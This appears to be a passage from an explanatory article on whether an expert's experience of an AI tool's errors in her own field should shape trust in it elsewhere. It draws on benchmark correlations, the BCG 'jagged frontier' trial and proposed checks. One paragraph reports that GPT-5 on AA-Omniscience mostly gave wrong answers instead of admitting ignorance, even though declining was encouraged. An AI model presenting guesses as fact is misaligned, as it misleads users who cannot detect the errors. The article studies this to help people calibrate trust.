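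The same kind of summary was the most harmful explanation for people who were somewhat familiar with a problem but weren't confident they could solve it. They did best when they saw arguments both for and against the AI's answer. A summary that helps someone who knows the subject can therefore mislead someone who doesn't, as written explanations misled lay people about skin diagnosis. This supports the idea that people are more likely to trust a wrong answer when they know less. But participants rated their own knowledge, and the problems they knew how to solve may also have been easier.

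Researchers could test the claim more directly by recruiting people from two professions and giving everyone the same AI answers in both fields. Suppose 50 doctors and 50 lawyers each see 20 medical and 20 legal answers, with 16 right in each set. Before reading the answers, they estimate how many in each set will be right. The table shows two possible results.

| Average estimate out of 20 | Doctors on medicine | Doctors on law | Lawyers on medicine | Lawyers on law |
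|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trust outside one's own field | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| More trust in AI on law | 14 | 17 | 14 | 17 |

The doctors give the same estimates in both rows, so a study of doctors alone could not tell the two explanations apart. In the first row, both professions expect too much of AI outside their own field and too little inside it. In the second, both professions think AI is better at law than at medicine.

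The participants would then read the answers and decide which to accept. If they expected AI to be equally accurate in both fields but accepted more wrong answers outside their own, they would be worse at finding errors there rather than more trusting of AI from the start.

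## Should an expert's experience of AI in one field guide its use in another?

An expert who catches AI making mistakes at work should usually lower their expectations of it in other fields, but often only a little. People already carry over some of what they learn about a tool from one task to the next. How much they should carry over depends on whether tools that do badly in one subject also do badly in others.

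### Is Gell-Mann amnesia a fallacy?

Crichton thought that a reader who catches a newspaper getting one subject wrong has a reason to doubt its coverage of others. He compared the newspaper to an untruthful witness, but that comparison doesn't fit AI well. A witness who lies about one thing has shown a willingness to lie, which could affect the rest of the testimony, whereas a chatbot that gets a tax rule wrong may have learned from too few texts about tax.

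The opposite view is that accuracy differs by subject, so it is unfair to doubt a tool's medical answers because of its legal mistakes. *Gell-Mann checks* describes how its author heard a philosophy teacher misunderstand nuclear power and concluded that everything the teacher had ever said might be wrong. This later seemed too harsh, because a philosophy teacher doesn't claim to understand reactors. A newspaper does claim to cover every subject with equal rigour, so its mistakes in one subject are a better reason to doubt its coverage of others. The difficulty of the subject also matters, because a newspaper that misunderstands AI, which is hard for a newcomer, gives less reason for doubt than one that misunderstands economics.

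Like the newspaper, a single chatbot covers every subject, usually in the same confident tone. But its accuracy may still vary between subjects, so we need to know by how much.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there are many AI tools, and the average tool is right 85% of the time in law and 85% of the time in medicine. The spread (standard deviation) is 8 percentage points in each field, so about two-thirds of the tools score between 77% and 93%. A lawyer finds that her tool is right only 69% of the time in law. Her best estimate for medicine is

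average in medicine + correlation × (her tool's accuracy in law − average in law)

The correlation measures how closely the tools' accuracy in one field follows their accuracy in the other. The estimate is 85 + 0.25 × (69 − 85) = 81% if the correlation is 0.25, and 73% if it is 0.75.

With a correlation of 0, the lawyer should ignore her experience and expect 85%. With a correlation of 1, she should expect 69% in medicine too. Each side of the argument would be right for some value of the correlation, and they disagree about what the actual value is.

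If all tools do poorly in law and the average there is also 69%, the lawyer's tool is typical, and she should still expect 85% in medicine. She should find out whether other tools make the same mistakes before she uses her experience in law to judge her tool in other fields.

### How closely do scores in different subjects agree?

Recent test scores suggest a fairly high correlation between AI models' performance on different kinds of task. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models that had all been scored on the same 12 standard tests by July 2026. The tests included academic knowledge, scientific programming and tasks resembling paid professional work. The models' rankings were positively correlated for every pair of tests, with an average correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics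 and coding, and 0.79 between tests from the same category.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two current chatbots. Zhu found that one general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests had in common and closely tracked release date. Adjusting for release date lowered its share to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the share may not have really changed.

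Model size has a similar effect. Zhu cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), which studied an older set of models and found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for size. In the lawyer's case, a correlation of 0.79 gives an estimate of 72% for medicine, and 0.48 gives 77%. Both estimates are below the average but above what she saw in law.

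A single average also hides large differences between subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, compared 4,272 models on multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects. Correlations between pairs of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. Models' rankings in law and medicine were almost the same as their overall rankings. In college mathematics, the correlation with the overall ranking was 0.44, so a mathematician's experience of these models would have been a much poorer guide to other subjects than a doctor's.

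These figures probably overstate the agreement among the chatbots that professionals use now. Community developers made about 98% of the models, mostly by modifying a small number of related originals. The models also ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger models tend to do better at everything. The researchers' method pulls each subject's scores towards the overall score. The low figure for mathematics may partly reflect guessing, since most of these models were small and got many of the questions wrong.

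Other comparisons found bigger differences between skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though a correlation like this could be based on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicts most scores from a single number for each model's ability. But it also describes a skill profile, common among Claude models at the time, of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A programmer who got good results from such a model when coding would have had poor grounds for trusting it to read a chart.

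Experts often catch chatbots making factual errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors with 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The models had no access to search and were told that it was better to decline than to answer wrongly. The top models in the six areas came from three different companies, and a model's general ability did not reliably predict how often it made things up. GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of the questions right, but on 81% of the rest it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and guessed much less often.

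Newer models have replaced all of these, but it is still useful to distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from its tendency to guess. An expert who catches a chatbot presenting a guess as fact has learned something about how it handles questions it can't answer. It may handle them the same way in another subject, even if it doesn't have the same gap in its knowledge there.

### Why an expert's own record can mislead

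The lawyer's 69% may not be a fair measure of her tool, even in law. Suppose it answers 90% of routine questions correctly and 60% of hard ones. If seven in ten of her questions are hard, it will get 69% of them right. For someone who asks one hard question in six, it would get 85% right. Her tool could then be average, and she would have no reason to expect it to do worse in medicine than other tools. The Delft faculty's lower ratings for more advanced questions suggest that this problem is real.

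She has probably also checked too few answers. If she tested 13 and found nine correct, she would measure 69% accuracy, but a tool that is really 85% accurate could easily score that low by chance. The table shows her best estimate for medicine, adjusted for the small sample.

| How the lawyer knows about the 69% | Correlation of 0.25 | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the tool's true accuracy | 81% | 73% |
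| 69 of 100 answers were right | 82% | 75% |
| Nine of 13 answers were right | 83% | 80% |

With only 13 answers, the correlation hardly matters, because the lawyer doesn't yet know much about her tool in law.

Her experience may also be out of date. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on a test of visual puzzles. The older model scored 41% and the newer one 75%, while the human average was 64.2%. Someone who judged the newer model by the older one's results would have underestimated it on these puzzles.

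Specialists may also count things as errors that wouldn't matter to anyone else. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* was written by a biomedical researcher with a PhD in geometry, who generally finds good newspapers accurate on both subjects. One scientist complained about headlines that credited Neanderthals with making people early risers, because Neanderthal genes explain only a small part of the differences in when people sleep. But he had called his own talk "Are neanderthals keeping me up at night?", although his research mainly linked those genes to waking early. The article suggests that experts may like to show off their knowledge and treat small mistakes as proof that a journalist has misunderstood the whole field.

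All this can make AI look worse in an expert's own field than it is. In other fields, the errors she misses make it look better than it is. If a tool is wrong 15% of the time and the lawyer catches only 30% of its medical errors, she will notice a mistake in fewer than 5% of its medical answers. Her experience with the tool in law is biased, but she may still learn more about the tool from it than from the tool's apparently clean record in medicine.

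### The consultants' experiment

The best-known evidence that AI can succeed at one task and fail at a similar one is a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which were first released as a working paper in September 2023. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and others had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

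About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new product, starting with ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and were 25.1% faster on average. Graders scored the quality of their work at 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the consultants without AI.

The other half had to recommend a strategy for a company's brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-4 handled the obvious numbers correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interviews. Many consultants followed GPT-4's advice and reached the wrong answer.

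| Brand strategy case | Correct answer | Average time | Score for coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders who scored coherence did not know the correct answer. They rated the AI users' arguments as clearer and more persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. A client outside the field could therefore have preferred the worse advice.

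Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven ability a "jagged technological frontier". Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, so even a person's own field can be too broad for judging AI. A consultant who knew that GPT-4 was good at market research wouldn't have known from that whether it could solve the brand case.

But the experiment did not test whether success at one task made people trust AI too much on the next, because each consultant did only one of the two assignments. It also included only one task at which AI failed, chosen by the researchers for that reason. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing that they had trouble finding a task at which skilled people would reliably beat AI, and settled on one that exploited GPT-4's blind spots. The 84% and 60% therefore show how much harm AI can do when it is convincingly wrong, but not how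 often that happens.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say any task may come within AI's abilities when a new model appears. Morris and colleagues propose measuring how uneven a model's abilities are by comparing it with people on each task, then calculating how much the results vary. In their example, which used the visual puzzles and a mathematics competition, this measure fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was better at both tasks but improved more at the weaker one. If this became a general pattern, performance in one subject would be a better guide to performance in another. But two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and in November 2026 current models still failed to meet Epoch AI's standards for its own work.

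### What would the expert use instead?

The lawyer then has to compare her estimate for medicine with her other options. If her alternative is a health website that is right 77% of the time, AI is the better choice with a correlation of 0.25, which gives an estimate of 81%, but not with a correlation of 0.75, which gives 73%. If she can easily ask a doctor who would be right 95% of the time, she should do that in either case. She should also consider which source's mistakes would do more harm and which are easier to notice.

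The same question applies to Crichton's newspaper reader. A post discussing *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* asks whom people should believe if they don't believe the press. Going straight to the experts may not solve the problem. The post cites a 2012 study of news coverage of 41 medical trials, which found misleading "spin" in the reports on about half of them. In most cases, the same kind of spin was already in the press release and the summary of the scientific article.

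A field's usual sources may be worse than AI when the research is weak, the available guide is out of date, or the only person to ask is guessing. The post's example is psychology, where going directly to experts can mislead people more than in some other fields because the quality of the work has been lower. But AI that learned from the same research may repeat its mistakes, so it is not automatically better.

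People can also be wrong to reject AI outside their own field. In the trial with 200 patient scenarios, primary care physicians' plans for specialist cases followed medical guidelines about twice as often after they saw AI advice. If they had rejected that advice because of AI's mistakes in primary care, their plans would have been worse. The consultants' own analysis was right 84% of the time, so they risked much more by following AI.

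### Ways to check AI outside one's own field

**Testing the tool on questions with known answers** is the most direct way to replace a general impression with evidence. Learning the correct answers made people rely less on the consistently wrong assistant. The questions should come from the unfamiliar field, so that the user doesn't have to guess how well the tool's accuracy carries over from one field to another. For example, a lawyer could use questions that a doctor has already answered for her, including some as hard as the ones she plans to ask.

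A small test can reveal a very bad tool but can't distinguish a good one from a slightly better one. Published exam questions can also mislead, because a model's training data may include the answers. Xie and colleagues mention this as a possible problem with their own ranking, where one group of models did suspiciously well.

**Forming a view before reading the answer** is less useful outside one's own field, where a first view is more likely to be wrong. The lawyer could still decide in advance what would count as a good answer, such as one based on a recent guideline that applies to the patient's age. That would give her something to check even if she couldn't make the diagnosis.

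The findings of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people judge a model's answers better when they can see a signal of its confidence. A planned trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, would test such signals with 50 doctors. In February 2026, its registry entry listed it as not yet enrolling and gave no results.

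Each doctor will diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. In three of the cases, the advice will contain serious errors. Half of the doctors will also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colour for each piece of advice. Three AI models will rate their confidence in the advice, and their average rating will determine the colour. It will be red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

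This design can show whether the warnings help doctors resist bad advice, and the three cases with sound advice will show whether the warnings make doctors reject good advice. But the trial combines two kinds of warning, so it can't show which one works. If all three models share a mistake, the signal could be green when the advice is wrong. And because the doctors will be working in medicine, a good result would not prove that the signals help people in fields they don't know.

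It helps to ask a colleague who knows the field, because they can often reject a mistake immediately, as the radiologist did with ChatGPT's advice on thyroid biopsies. Suppose AI is right 81% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a colleague is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they will be right about 97% of the time. When they disagree, the colleague will be right about two-thirds of the time. A second chatbot is a weaker check if it makes the same mistake because it was trained on similar texts.

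Not everyone has such a colleague. Hayati and colleagues point out that some researchers work in communities where they rarely meet experts from other fields, and that limited budgets can prevent collaboration. Those researchers may have the most use for AI in an unfamiliar subject but the fewest people who can check its answers. When they can get only a short conversation with an expert, they can ask about the one or two claims their decision depends on instead of sending the whole answer.
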